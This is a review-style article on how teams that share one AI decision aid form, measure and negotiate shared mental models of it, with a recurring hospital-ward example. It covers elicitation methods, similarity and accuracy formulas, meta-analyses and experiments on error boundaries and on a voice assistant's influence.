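# Shared Mental Models and Collective Sensemaking in Teams That Use One AI System

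## Mental models, shared mental models and sensemaking

People who work with a machine form a picture of what it does and when it goes wrong. When several people work with the same machine, their pictures may agree or conflict, and since about 1990 psychologists have studied how this affects the way teams coordinate and perform. In many workplaces the machine is now an AI decision aid, a system that gives recommendations, predictions or analysis while people make the final decision.

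Suppose an AI system on a hospital ward rates a patient's risk of deterioration as high and recommends a transfer to intensive care. Three colleagues read the recommendation on the same screen. The nurse attributes the rating to one high heart-rate reading, taken just after the patient walked back from the bathroom. The junior doctor assumes the system has found a pattern in the blood results that no person would spot. The senior doctor thinks it rates almost every patient as high risk on the day after surgery. They may still agree on what to do with this patient. But the nurse expects the rating to drop at the next reading, the junior doctor expects it to stay high, and the senior doctor expects the same warning for the patient in the next bed.

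### Mental models

Each of the three has a mental model of the aid, an internal picture of how it works that they use to explain and predict what it does. The psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote in 1943 of "small-scale models" of reality in the mind. Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics, observed in 1971 that nobody has a city or a government in his head, only selected concepts and relationships that stand in for the real thing. Philip Johnson-Laird developed the idea into a theory of human cognition in the early 1980s. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review that traces this history, stresses that crude models can still work. It gives the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's example of people who press the clear key on a calculator many more times than they need to. They have misunderstood the calculator, but they get the right sums, so they have no reason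 to think again. The nurse's theory about heart-rate readings could likewise last for months if it happens to fit some of the alarms.

People store mental models in long-term memory, and the models change slowly. People can "run" a mental model to make a prediction, which distinguishes it from situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening now. Some researchers think people revise their models bit by bit, while others think people keep an old model until somebody offers them a new one. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reports that inaccurate models can be hard to correct once people have them.

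### From one person to a team

The theory of shared mental models began with the practical problem of training teams. In *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) argued that people who understand their task and each other in similar ways can predict what a teammate will need or do next and act on that without stopping to talk. A shared mental model is the part of teammates' mental models that is similar or compatible enough for them to coordinate.

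One proposal is that each team member holds up to four mental models. The equipment model covers the technology and how it works. The task model covers procedures, likely outcomes and how to respond to them. The team interaction model covers roles and who talks to whom, and the team model covers what teammates know, prefer and are good at. Later researchers mostly combine these into taskwork models (equipment and task) and teamwork models (team interaction and team).

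Mathieu, Goodwin and colleagues (2000), in *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a flight-combat simulation. Pairs with more similar mental models of taskwork or teamwork coordinated and communicated better, and pairs that coordinated and communicated better performed better. Similarity had no significant direct link to performance. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, did find a direct link in 71 combat teams of the Singapore army. Lim and Klein suggest that time pressure explains the difference, since soldiers have little chance to talk during an ambush.

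That explanation matters when applying the theory to AI advice. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) place teams on a spectrum from military and medical action teams to decision-oriented teams, such as management consultants. Action teams need members who can anticipate one another. A group weighing an AI recommendation often has time to talk and can resolve some of its disagreements, so it may benefit less from holding similar models beforehand.

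It is also unclear where an AI decision aid belongs in the scheme. Lim and Klein count equipment as taskwork, which would put the aid alongside the radio and the rifle. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, also places knowledge of how the AI works in the equipment model, but calls the AI a "team member with agency". Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, treat a person's understanding of the AI's reasoning as a kind of teamwork model. Which earlier findings carry over to AI depends on this classification, because in a second laboratory study, from 2005, Mathieu and co-workers found that similar taskwork models predicted performance and similar teamwork models did not.

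### What "shared" can mean

"Shared" has at least three meanings in this literature. The three colleagues on the ward would have identical models if they all described the aid in the same way, including the cases in which it fails. Their models would overlap if they all knew that it exaggerates risk after surgery, but each also knew things about it that the others did not. Their models would be merely compatible if the nurse understood the stray readings, the senior doctor understood the surgical cases, and each relied on the other to speak up.

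Lindley, Burlin and colleagues take the loosest of these views in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (2026). Teammates may know different things, interpret them differently and even disagree, as long as they understand the differences well enough to coordinate. Catholijn Jonker and colleagues (2010) proposed a much stricter definition, in which models are shared to the extent that they produce the same answers to the same questions about the task and the team.

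Under Jonker's definition, three people who are wrong about the aid in the same way share a model perfectly. Researchers therefore distinguish similarity, how closely teammates' models agree, from accuracy, how closely a model matches the thing it describes. Similarity is enough for some purposes, such as passing in a corridor, where people can keep to the left or the right as long as they all do the same. Accuracy also matters with an AI decision aid, because how often the aid errs after surgery is a matter of fact. If teammates agree on the wrong answer, they will all make the same mistake, with no disagreement to warn them.

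Compatible mental models depend on team members knowing who knows what, which is called transactive memory. Daniel Wegner and his co-workers developed the idea in the 1980s by studying close couples, who tend to divide the remembering between them. They reasoned that because such couples already have a working arrangement, an experimenter who imposed a different one might make their memory worse. Work groups do something similar when members treat each other as external memory and look things up by asking. But members can be wrong about who knows what, and *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* distinguishes the accuracy of their beliefs about each other's expertise from how widely they share those beliefs. If everyone on the ward wrongly believes that the junior doctor is the one who understands the AI, they will all consult the wrong person.

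Transactive memory concerns who knows what, but it does not guarantee that members will share that knowledge in discussion. This is the difficulty in a hidden profile, a group task in which members can find the best answer only by combining facts that each holds alone.

### Sensemaking

A mental model is a structure in memory. Sensemaking is the activity of working out what an ambiguous event means, and people use their mental models to do it and sometimes change them in the process. The organisational theorist Karl Weick developed the concept of sensemaking from the late 1960s onwards. In his account, people face a stream of events, pick out a few cues, and look back over them to build an explanation that is plausible enough to act on, though it may be false. All three explanations on the ward are plausible, and the colleagues cannot tell from the recommendation alone which of them, if any,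 is right.

Some writers treat sensemaking as an individual mental process, while others treat it as something people do together. Comes (2026) takes the social view in *Sensemaking AI* and contrasts sensemaking with the textbook picture of a decision, in which the problem and goals are clear at the start. In complex situations, people have to work out what is happening before they can choose a response, and their goals may change as their understanding does.

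Collective sensemaking is how people work out together what ambiguous events or outputs mean. *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* (2026) describes it as a repeated cycle of individual interpretation, communication and negotiation that produces a provisional understanding people can act on. On the ward, the nurse mentions the heart rate, the senior doctor objects that two other surgical patients got the same rating this morning, and the junior doctor opens the blood results to check. They may revise the understanding they reach when the next odd alarm occurs.

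An AI system can also take part in interpretation. A system that writes a paragraph about early infection, rather than giving only a risk score, offers an explanation that staff would otherwise have to work out themselves. *Envisioning Sensemaking* predicts that this can cause problems, because teams may spend extra time re-checking work they would normally trust, or may accept the AI's contribution without negotiation.

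### The framework of Holstein and Satzger

Holstein and Satzger assume that people's mental models change as they use an AI system and that the system's designers can influence how, whereas most research on AI advice has treated the person who receives it as fixed. They split what a person needs to understand into three models and assign one mechanism to each.

| Mental model | What the person understands | Mechanism | Forms of the mechanism |
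|---|---|---|---|
| Domain model | The task, and what the case data mean | Data contextualisation | Direct: charts, distributions, correlations. Mediated: an algorithm picks out clusters, similar cases or influential variables |
| Information-processing model | How the AI turns inputs into outputs, and when it fails | Reasoning transparency | Intrinsic: a model simple enough to follow, such as a decision tree. Mediated: an added explanation of an opaque model |
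| Complementarity awareness | Where the person is better than the AI, and where it is better than the person | Performance feedback | Individual: the person's own record. Comparative: the person's record beside the AI's |

Transparency here means information about how the AI produced an output, how confident it is in that output and what its limits are. Performance feedback is information about whether past decisions by the people, the AI or the team were correct.

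The framework's three propositions have the same form. Proposition 1 is that data contextualisation during decision-making improves people's grasp of the relevant context, which helps them develop their domain model and ultimately raises the joint performance of person and AI. Proposition 2 is the same claim about reasoning transparency and the information-processing model, and Proposition 3 is the same claim about performance feedback and complementarity awareness. Each proposition contains two claims that can fail separately. For example, an explanation might teach people nothing about the AI, or it might teach them a lot without improving their decisions.

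Holstein and Satzger illustrate the three models with an engineer who watches for anomalies in a manufacturing process. When an AI system flags one, she uses her information-processing model to recognize that the system has responded to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a gradual rise. From her domain model, she knows that in winter such a curve most likely means somebody opened the windows, which does not affect product quality. Her complementarity awareness gives her the confidence to override the alert.

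The example also shows why each model is of little use without the others. If she did not know what had triggered the alert, she might never connect it with the windows. If she knew about the windows but believed that the system's judgements were generally better than hers, she might stop the line anyway. That would be over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI when it is right. An engineer who had dismissed ten alerts as the result of open windows could easily make this error on the eleventh.

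Holstein and Satzger acknowledge that the mechanisms can also do harm. Contextual information may draw attention to a misleading pattern, an oversimplified explanation may give a false idea of how the AI works, and feedback on a small or unrepresentative set of cases may create unwarranted confidence.

Holstein and Satzger derived the propositions in their conceptual framework from existing theories of situation awareness, transparency and metacognition (people's understanding of their own thinking), and did not test them. They use "human-AI team" mainly to mean one person working with one AI system, where the person makes the final decision. They treat decision-makers as broadly alike, though they note that expertise and willingness to trust vary. They treat learning from colleagues only as a supplement that changes how a person takes in the information the three mechanisms provide.

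That last assumption matters a great deal for a team. If the engineer is in a control room and a colleague on the factory floor opens the window, only the colleague knows the fact that explains the alert. No chart or explanation on the engineer's screen will supply it unless the system has data about windows. Holstein and Satzger list team use among the questions for future research. They suggest that people who use one AI together may need shared mental models as well as individual ones, and that collective sensemaking could alter the effect of all three mechanisms. They leave open whether it does, and in which direction.

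### An adviser to the team or a member of it

Research on "human-AI teams" mixes two settings. In one, an AI decision aid advises a group of people, as on the ward. In the other, the AI has its own tasks and people depend on it to do them. Comes similarly distinguishes human-AI teams, made up of a few people and machines, from a single AI system that supports many people, such as an early-warning system for a large population.

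When the AI is an adviser, the people on the team hold the shared mental model, and the AI is its subject. Their models of the AI can agree or be accurate even if the AI has no model of them. The team configuration also matters. It consists of the team's size, its members' expertise, rank and roles, and who can see and operate the AI.

When the AI is a team member, people need to understand it and it needs to understand them. Lindley and colleagues give the example of a scientific team in which one researcher sets the hypothesis, another oversees data-gathering, an AI agent writes the analysis code and a statistician reviews the result. The agent needs some representation of what the others are doing and why, and it can keep working from a plan that they have dropped. Lindley and colleagues use "understand" for an agent only to refer to the representations it maintains and the actions it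 produces. They distinguish between human mental models, machine representations and the observable fit between people's and agents' actions.

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* reviewed the evidence about shared models between people and AI team members in 2022 and found it thin. The reviewers had not yet seen a convincing quantitative link between any version of the concept and better team performance. Gervits and colleagues claimed such support in a 2020 experiment, but they compared robots with and without a suitable architecture and never measured what the human teammates thought. Hanna and Richards found in 2018 that people who reported more shared understanding with a virtual agent also trusted it more, but the study relied on participants' own ratings.

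Results like these have little bearing on the ward, because whether a person and an agent understand each other differs from whether two people agree about an adviser. A nurse and a doctor could each feel that they understood the aid perfectly while expecting opposite things of it. The same product can also be both adviser and agent in one afternoon, answering a team's question and then writing its analysis code.

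## Measuring agreement and accuracy in a team's model of an AI

Some questionnaires, such as van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues' (2022) scale for perceived shared mental models, measure whether teammates feel they see things the same way. To find out whether teammates actually agree about an AI decision aid, and whether any of them is right, a researcher has to draw out each person's mental model separately, then compare it with the other teammates' models and with the AI's behaviour.

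### Drawing out a mental model

Researchers call this step elicitation. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* borrows Donald Norman's distinction among a system, the engineers' model of it, the user's mental model of it, and the researcher's model of that mental model. A study produces only the last of these, and every method leaves something out of it.

The quickest method is to list the AI's inputs and ask each person how much each one counts. Chiang and colleagues asked about feature importance this way in groups advised by an AI. The answers are numbers, so they are easy to compare across teammates. But the researcher chooses the list, and people may hold views that don't fit it. The nurse on the ward thinks the aid overreacts to a heart rate taken just after a walk to the bathroom, but can't record that by rating "heart rate", and a single rating can't show that an input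 matters only after surgery. Asking can also change the answer. The same review warns that asking people how trustworthy an AI is may make them more sceptical of it.

Another method is to show people a case and ask what the AI will recommend. This requires no introspection, and it fits Jonker's strict definition of a shared model as one that produces the same answers to the same questions. But people can score well without knowing anything about the AI. A good doctor can work out the right answer and assume the AI will give it too. And if the AI rates nine in ten surgical patients as high risk, someone who always predicts "high" will be right nine times in ten.

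The informative cases are therefore the ones the AI gets wrong, and some researchers ask people to predict these errors directly. This method is the most relevant to over-reliance and under-reliance, but it requires cases with a known correct answer and enough errors to test. If an AI errs in 5% of cases, a test of 40 typical cases will contain about two errors. Researchers can include more errors, but participants may then conclude that the AI is worse than it is.

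In concept mapping and card sorting, people arrange ideas about a system and show how they connect. These methods capture the content and structure of a person's knowledge, and they are popular in research on human teams. But they are slow, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) point out in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* that they are least practical in medical, military and disaster-response work, where researchers most want to use them.

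Interviews are the most likely way to discover the nurse's theory about the bathroom, because she can raise something the researcher never thought of. Participants have even more control over what comes up if they think aloud while working or teach the system to somebody else. But two people's accounts are hard to compare, and both depend on how well people can report their own thinking. Observation doesn't rely on self-report, but behavior can be hard to interpret, since a nurse who ignores an alert may distrust the aid or may be busy.

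Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They found that the choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on theory. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, add that the methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare. They also think that mistaken mental models can do more harm when the AI is an agent. Their example is a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a .gitignore list, which tells version-control software what to leave out. This mistake, which ratings of input features would not reveal, exposes sensitive data to an outside company.

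### Formulas for similarity and accuracy

Suppose each of *n* teammates rates the importance of the same features. Call member *i*'s list of ratings *mᵢ* and the list of the AI's true feature weights *w*. The correlation *r* between two lists runs from 1, when they rise and fall together, to −1, when they are exact opposites.

Similarity is the mean correlation over all pairs of teammates:

*S* = [2 / *n*(*n* − 1)] × Σ *r*(*mᵢ*, *mⱼ*), summed over every pair *i* < *j*

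Accuracy is the mean correlation between each teammate's ratings and the AI's weights:

*A* = (1 / *n*) × Σ *r*(*mᵢ*, *w*), summed over every member *i*

Take an aid that scores risk from four features, where rank 4 marks the most important.

| | Heart rate | Blood results | Age | Days since surgery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's true ranks | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Ana | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
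| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −0.8 |
| Caro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | −0.8 |

Ana has only the two least important features in the wrong order. Ben's and Caro's rankings are identical (a similarity of 1), and both are the exact reverse of Ana's (−1 each). Mean similarity is therefore (1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −0.33, and mean accuracy is (0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8) / 3 = −0.27.

The three discuss the aid, and Ana adopts the majority's view. Similarity rises from −0.33 to 1, while accuracy falls from −0.27 to −0.8. If Ben and Caro had adopted Ana's view instead, similarity would also have risen to 1, but accuracy would have risen to 0.8, so measuring only similarity would not distinguish the two outcomes.

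The two quantities are linked, however. If each list is centred on its mean and scaled to length 1, the correlation between two lists is their dot product, and the average of the teammates' vectors has length √[(1 + (*n* − 1)*S*) / *n*]. Mean accuracy must lie between minus and plus that length. Before the discussion the length was 0.33, so the team could not have been very right or very wrong on average. Afterwards it was 1. Greater agreement therefore allows more serious shared error as well as higher accuracy, to the same degree.

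The formulas can give misleading scores. Correlation ignores scale, so a person who thinks every input matters twice as much as it does still gets a perfect score. With only four features, somebody who ranks them at random will score 0.8 or better one time in six. Averages also count useful specialisation as disagreement. If the nurse knows about stray readings and the senior doctor knows about surgical patients, their similarity score may be low even though together they could catch both kinds of error.

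A harder problem is that *w* may not exist. A simple scoring formula has weights that anyone can look up, but a large neural network has no short list of them. Researchers can estimate which inputs mattered, but Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) caution in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* that small changes in the input can dramatically alter the explanations from two popular techniques, LIME and SHAP. A prediction test gives a firmer standard for such systems, because the researcher can run the AI and see what it does.

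### The link to performance in all-human teams

The best evidence that similarity and accuracy are worth measuring comes from research on human teams. But these researchers study mental models of the task and the team, not of an AI, and they usually measure accuracy by comparing those models with an expert's.

In their flight-simulation study of 56 pairs, Mathieu and colleagues asked people to judge how closely concepts were related, two at a time, and compared the resulting patterns. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list a study of 56 teams, evidently this one, with correlations of .17 between similarity and team process and .14 between similarity and performance. Lim and Klein collected comparable judgements from their combat teams and analysed them with Pathfinder, a program that turns ratings into a network of the strongest links. They also measured accuracy, which, like similarity, predicted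 how expert assessors rated the teams.

Meta-analyses pool such studies. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus wrote the larger of the two 2010 analyses, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues published the update, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, in 2017.

| Analysis | What the studies measured | Correlation with team performance |
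|---|---|---|
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 23 studies | Similarity | .33 |
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 65 studies | Similarity | .30 |
| | Accuracy | .34 |
| | Transactive memory | .44 |
| Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 128 studies | Similarity and accuracy combined | .39 |
| | Transactive memory | .29 |

A correlation of .30 means that similarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance. The correlation for accuracy is slightly higher, at .34, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to show that accuracy matters more (.22 to .38 for similarity and .26 to .42 for accuracy). DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that the true correlation varies more across settings for similarity (mostly .05 to .54) than for accuracy (mostly .21 to .47). One possible reason is that agreement helps a team only when its members agree on something roughly right, but the analysis did not test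 this.

In most of these teams, agreement and accuracy probably went together, because people who learn a job from the same instructors and manuals tend to converge on the correct procedure. People who meet a new AI system often have no such training, so they may be more likely to agree on something false. If so, the figures for similarity would overstate how useful agreement about an AI is.

The 65-study analysis also tested the prediction that similar and accurate models matter most in action teams and least in decision-making teams. Their correlation with performance was instead lowest in action teams (.25), higher in decision-making teams (.40) and highest in project teams (.52). This counts against the idea that a group with time to discuss an AI's advice can do without a common model beforehand.

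How researchers elicit mental models affects the result about as much as the type of team does. In the 23-study analysis, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that similarity correlated with performance at .23 when researchers used ratings of relatedness, .31 with concept maps or card sorts, and .39 with questionnaires. For coordination and other team processes, the correlations were .27 with relatedness ratings, .17 with concept maps or card sorts, and −.05 with questionnaires. A researcher who used only questionnaires would therefore conclude that similar mental models are unrelated to how well people coordinate. Some of these figures rest on as few as three studies, so the exact values deserve little weight.

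Later work has left the overall correlation at about .35 for all kinds of team cognition. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, found the same value as the 2017 update, but this hardly confirms it independently, since both drew on 107 results and almost the same number of teams (7,778 and 7,775). They also showed that the correlation ranges from .22 to .42 depending on the team. They argue that shared cognition matters most where a team has few other supports, such as a clear line of authority or a common background. These are all correlations, and the influence may partly run the other way, because teams that work well together have more opportunity to develop similar models.

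### Knowing where an AI fails

A person who knows when an aid fails can override it in those cases and follow it in the rest. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues defined an AI's error boundary as the division between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong, and asked what makes that boundary easy to learn.

Their participants, working alone and online, inspected objects in a simulated factory. In each round, a participant saw an object and the AI's recommendation, then either accepted the recommendation or did the work without it. Participants lost more by accepting bad advice than they gained by accepting good advice. They saw the outcome of each round, so they could gradually learn where the AI went wrong.

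Bansal and colleagues varied how simple and how consistent the AI's error boundary was. The boundary is simpler if the AI fails only on small blue objects than if it also fails on large red ones and anything square. It is more consistent if the AI fails on every small blue object rather than just some of them. Participants did better when the boundary was simple and consistent, and worse when the objects had more features to keep track of. An AI that makes a few more errors, all of a recognisable kind, may therefore lead to better decisions than a more accurate one.

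The experiment inferred people's understanding from their performance and, as Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) note in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, did not capture their mental models directly. A participant might have lost money because they misunderstood the AI, or because they took risks despite understanding it. The study also does not show what teammates would do. People who had seen different errors could pool them and find the boundary faster, or each could settle on a different simple rule.

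Srivastava and colleagues later tested a way to make the boundary easier to see without explaining the algorithm. Their participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars with the help of an "AI Mission Computer". In one phase, with 90 people, the computer was always right. In another, also with 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a specific condition that participants did not know about. Some participants first looked at the context (the satellite positions, the weather and the entry angle), while others went straight to the proposed trajectory. Those who saw the context first made better judgements, both before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and were better at telling where the AI failed.

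Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, used a more direct measure, asking users to rate an AI's performance and comparing their ratings with the expected values. In the experiments, decisions were faster and more accurate when the user and the AI each had a model of the other. When only one had a model of the other, the effects were mixed. Each team consisted of one person and one AI, so the experiments did not measure agreement between people.

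### The item-response approach

Educational testers use item response theory to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the student's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Kelly and colleagues apply this approach to beliefs by asking people how well another test-taker did. They use the answers to estimate how able people think the test-taker is and how difficult people think the questions are for that test-taker.

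In the experiment, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. For the AI system, the researchers used language models of the time whose scores matched the human scores on each topic. Any difference between the estimates for AI and for other people therefore reflected what participants believed about them, not a real difference in performance.

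A third of the participants never learned the true scores. On average they guessed that another person would get 0.8 more questions right than they did, and that an AI would get 3.0 more. The other participants saw the true scores after every set. They adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less from one topic to another.

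This last result matters for teams because, if everyone starts out assuming that an AI is about equally good at everything, teammates will agree with each other before they have any experience of it, and their shared picture of the AI will include no weaknesses. This is an inference, because Kelly and colleagues studied people one at a time, but their method would extend easily to a team. Each member would estimate the AI's ability by topic, and the formulas for similarity and accuracy would apply to these lists of estimates. The lists would show where people think the AI is weak, but not why.

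### Inferring misalignment from actions

All of these methods interrupt people to ask them questions, which is rarely possible during an operation. In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare* (2021), Sangwon Seo and colleagues proposed inferring from teammates' actions whether they are using different mental models. They eventually aim to build a computer coach that could alert the team when this happens.

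The method needs a description of the task, including the possible situations and actions, and a list of the mental models that a teammate might hold. It also needs an estimate of how somebody with each model would act in each situation, and a record of what the team did. Following Bayes' rule, it calculates how probable the recorded actions would be if the teammates held each combination of models, and multiplies the result by how probable that combination was beforehand. If the most probable combination gives teammates different models, the method reports a misalignment.

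A simplified version for an AI decision aid shows the arithmetic. Suppose each staff member believes either that the aid is reliable for all patients or that it exaggerates risk after surgery, and that the two beliefs are equally likely at first. Staff who think it is reliable accept 90% of its alerts about surgical patients, and staff who think it exaggerates accept 30%. The senior doctor overrides two such alerts. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under the first belief and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 under the second, so there is a 98% chance that the doctor thinks the aid exaggerates. On another shift, the nurse accepts two such alerts, so there is a 90% chance that she thinks it is reliable. The chance that they hold different beliefs is then about 88%.

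The calculation would mislead if the doctor had overridden the alerts because intensive care was full. The method depends on accurate estimates of how people act on their beliefs, and it cannot discover a belief that is missing from the list. It also cannot distinguish between two mental models that lead to the same actions, so it may miss a difference about rare cases until one occurs.

Seo and colleagues tested the method on two simulated scenarios derived from real teamwork in cardiac surgery, and it detected more than 75% of the misalignments. The simulated teammates followed rules that the researchers had written, unlike real surgeons and nurses, who get tired, improvise and change their minds. The mental models in the test were also of the surgical task, not of an AI adviser. Even if the method worked for advice from an AI, it would show only that the nurse and the doctor disagree about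 the aid. To find out which of them is right, someone would still have to compare the aid's alerts with what happened to the patients.

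## How individual impressions of an AI become shared

A nurse and a doctor can work together for months with different beliefs about an AI system without realizing it. For their beliefs to converge, each has to see some of the AI's outputs and form a private explanation of them. Someone then voices part of an explanation, colleagues accept or challenge it, and the team settles on a working account of the AI. Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time, in conversations between two people or in all-human teams. A few have observed people using one AI together.

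### What each person sees and makes of it

Teammates rarely start with the same evidence. Suppose an aid makes a certain kind of mistake in 5% of cases, and each of the three colleagues on the ward sees 20 of its ratings, all for different patients. Each colleague has a 64% chance of seeing the mistake at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance that at least one of them sees it is 95%, because together they see 60 ratings, but the chance that all three do is only 26%. So in about seven out of ten such teams, someone has seen a kind of mistake that a colleague has not.

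If they pool what they have seen, they will know more about the aid than any one of them does. But each has probably already come up with an explanation for the ratings, and one or two odd cases fit many explanations. The nurse could have started to form the theory about heart-rate readings after only a couple of alarms.

First impressions of an AI are often too favourable. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues report that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time because people overestimate them at first. The trivia players in Kelly and colleagues' experiment expected more of an AI than of another person before they had seen its scores. Someone who starts with high expectations may dismiss the AI's first few errors as exceptions, while a colleague who happened to meet two false alarms on the first day may never give it a fair trial. Even if their experiences become similar over the following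 months, the two could still hold different beliefs about the AI.

### From a private explanation to common ground

The nurse may never mention the walk to the bathroom, perhaps because she thinks it is obvious or assumes the doctors have already allowed for it. Even if she speaks, she may only say, "That's just the heart rate," and leave out the walk, which her colleagues could use to predict the next false alarm.

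*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people in conversation rely on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they hold mutually. They add to it through grounding, in which a speaker presents something and the listener gives evidence of having understood. The evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", a reply that fits, or simply continued attention. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, and she replies, "have a car?" Alan has uttered the question, but he succeeds in asking it only when he confirms what he said and she goes on to answer.

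People stop clarifying what they mean once they believe they have understood each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", as Clark and Brennan put it. This saves time, but it also explains how a team can agree on how to describe an AI while meaning different things. Suppose the senior doctor says that the aid is "jumpy after surgery", and everybody nods. The doctor means that it rates nearly every surgical patient as high risk. The nurse thinks the doctor is talking about stray readings, and the junior doctor thinks the aid picks up infections early. If they only need to decide whether to move one patient, "jumpy" may be good enough. They will discover the misunderstanding only when somebody has to predict what the aid will do with a different patient.

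Silence can also pass for agreement. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how partners settle on a way of referring to something. They could repair, expand or replace a description until both accepted it, but they preferred a procedure that took less joint effort, in which the speaker offers a simple phrase and the listener accepts it by letting the conversation move on. The same preference probably favours the first explanation that anyone offers of an AI's behaviour, since people can accept it by saying nothing, whereas an objection takes at least one more turn and usually a reply. In a group of three, when one listener says "right", the other may seem to agree too, even without saying anything.

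People can understand an explanation without believing it, and research on team learning suggests that teams need to argue as well as listen. This research distinguishes between offering an interpretation (construction), building on somebody else's (co-construction), and working through disagreements by giving reasons (constructive conflict). Researchers studied all three behaviors in 27 three-person teams of business students, who ran companies in a simulated economy. Each student wrote down which variables affected the company's success and how. The researchers turned each student's answers into a map of linked concepts, then counted the concepts and links that appeared in at least two of a team's three maps.

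Teams that reported more constructive conflict had more overlap in their mental models. Co-construction had almost no correlation with overlap, and the relationship turned negative once the researchers controlled for the other two behaviours, possibly because people can keep adding to each other's remarks without checking whether they mean the same thing. Teams with more overlap also ran more valuable companies, with standardised coefficients between .43 and .51, but their ratings of their own effectiveness were not reliably higher.

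The students reported their own behaviour after the fact, and the researchers measured overlap rather than accuracy. Still, the finding suggests that the most useful remarks on the ward are those that prompt someone to explain what they mean. When the junior doctor says, "But two patients who hadn't had surgery got the same rating," the senior doctor has to explain what "jumpy" means. The senior doctor wouldn't have to do so if the junior doctor just nodded or told another story about a jumpy alarm.

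Eventually the team stops discussing the aid and acts on its working account of how the aid behaves. That account may be wrong or go out of date. It also leaves out detail. A phrase like "jumpy after surgery" is easy to pass on to the next shift, but they will hear it without the cases that led to it.

### A voice assistant in twenty teams

In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) recorded how one AI assistant changed the way people talked to each other. Their 69 participants, with a mean age of about 22, worked on video calls in 20 teams of three or four. Each team had 40 minutes to solve a puzzle by working out the rules behind curses on treasure chests full of gems. Each chest carried one or more curses. The octopus curse, for example, applied when none of the gems touched. Each curse was represented by a symbol that had no settled name, so one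 team might call a pair of crossed swords "duel" and another "swords".

The assistant, called the AI Puzzle Master, appeared as a black screen with a name on it. It played a recorded clue about every five to seven minutes and could not hear or answer the team. The researchers randomly assigned five teams to each of four versions, which combined either an actor's voice or an obviously synthetic one with either helpful or misleading clues. For example, the assistant told teams in the helpful versions that the octopus rule had to do with the separation between gems, and told teams in the misleading versions that it had to do with their sizes.

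Teams change their vocabulary as they work, with or without an assistant, so a before-and-after comparison would be weak evidence that the assistant caused the change. Zvelebilova and colleagues therefore treated each clue as a separate intervention. When the assistant played the clue about the pirate curse, they measured how the team's words for that curse changed from just before the clue to just after. They also measured the change over the same minutes in the team's words for the octopus and the other curses, which the clue had not mentioned. The difference between the two changes is the estimated effect of the clue, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

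The clues changed what teams talked about. People were about 1.5 times as likely to discuss a curse after the assistant mentioned it as at other times. The effect did not differ significantly among the four versions, so misleading clues in a synthetic voice drew about as much attention as good clues in a human voice.

The clues also changed the words people used. For each item in the puzzle, the researchers tracked the cumulative share of mentions that used the assistant's term. One team said "diamond" seven times in the first 15 minutes. Then the assistant used the word "gem" in a misleading clue, and the team's next eight mentions were all "gem". The team's cumulative share would have risen from 0 to only 53% (8 of 15 mentions), even though it had switched completely to the assistant's term. Because the measure includes all earlier mentions, a modest change in it can reflect a large change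 in how people currently speak.

Across all teams, a clue raised the share for the curse it mentioned by 6 percentage points. The table gives the estimates for each version and two other measures.

| Voice and clues | Change in use of the AI's terms for curses | Agreement in answers about the team | Pronouns per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, helpful | +15 points | Medium | 281 |
| Human, misleading | +11 points | Lowest | 223 |
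| Synthetic, helpful | +6 points | Medium | 269 |
| Synthetic, misleading | −1 point | Highest | 297 |

The human voice mattered more than the quality of the clues. For the general words "gem" and "symbol", however, the effect of quality reversed. Use of the assistant's terms fell by 16 points after helpful clues and rose by about 11 after misleading ones. This result comes from only two words, and the assistant never mentioned symbols, so it is much less reliable than the result for the curses.

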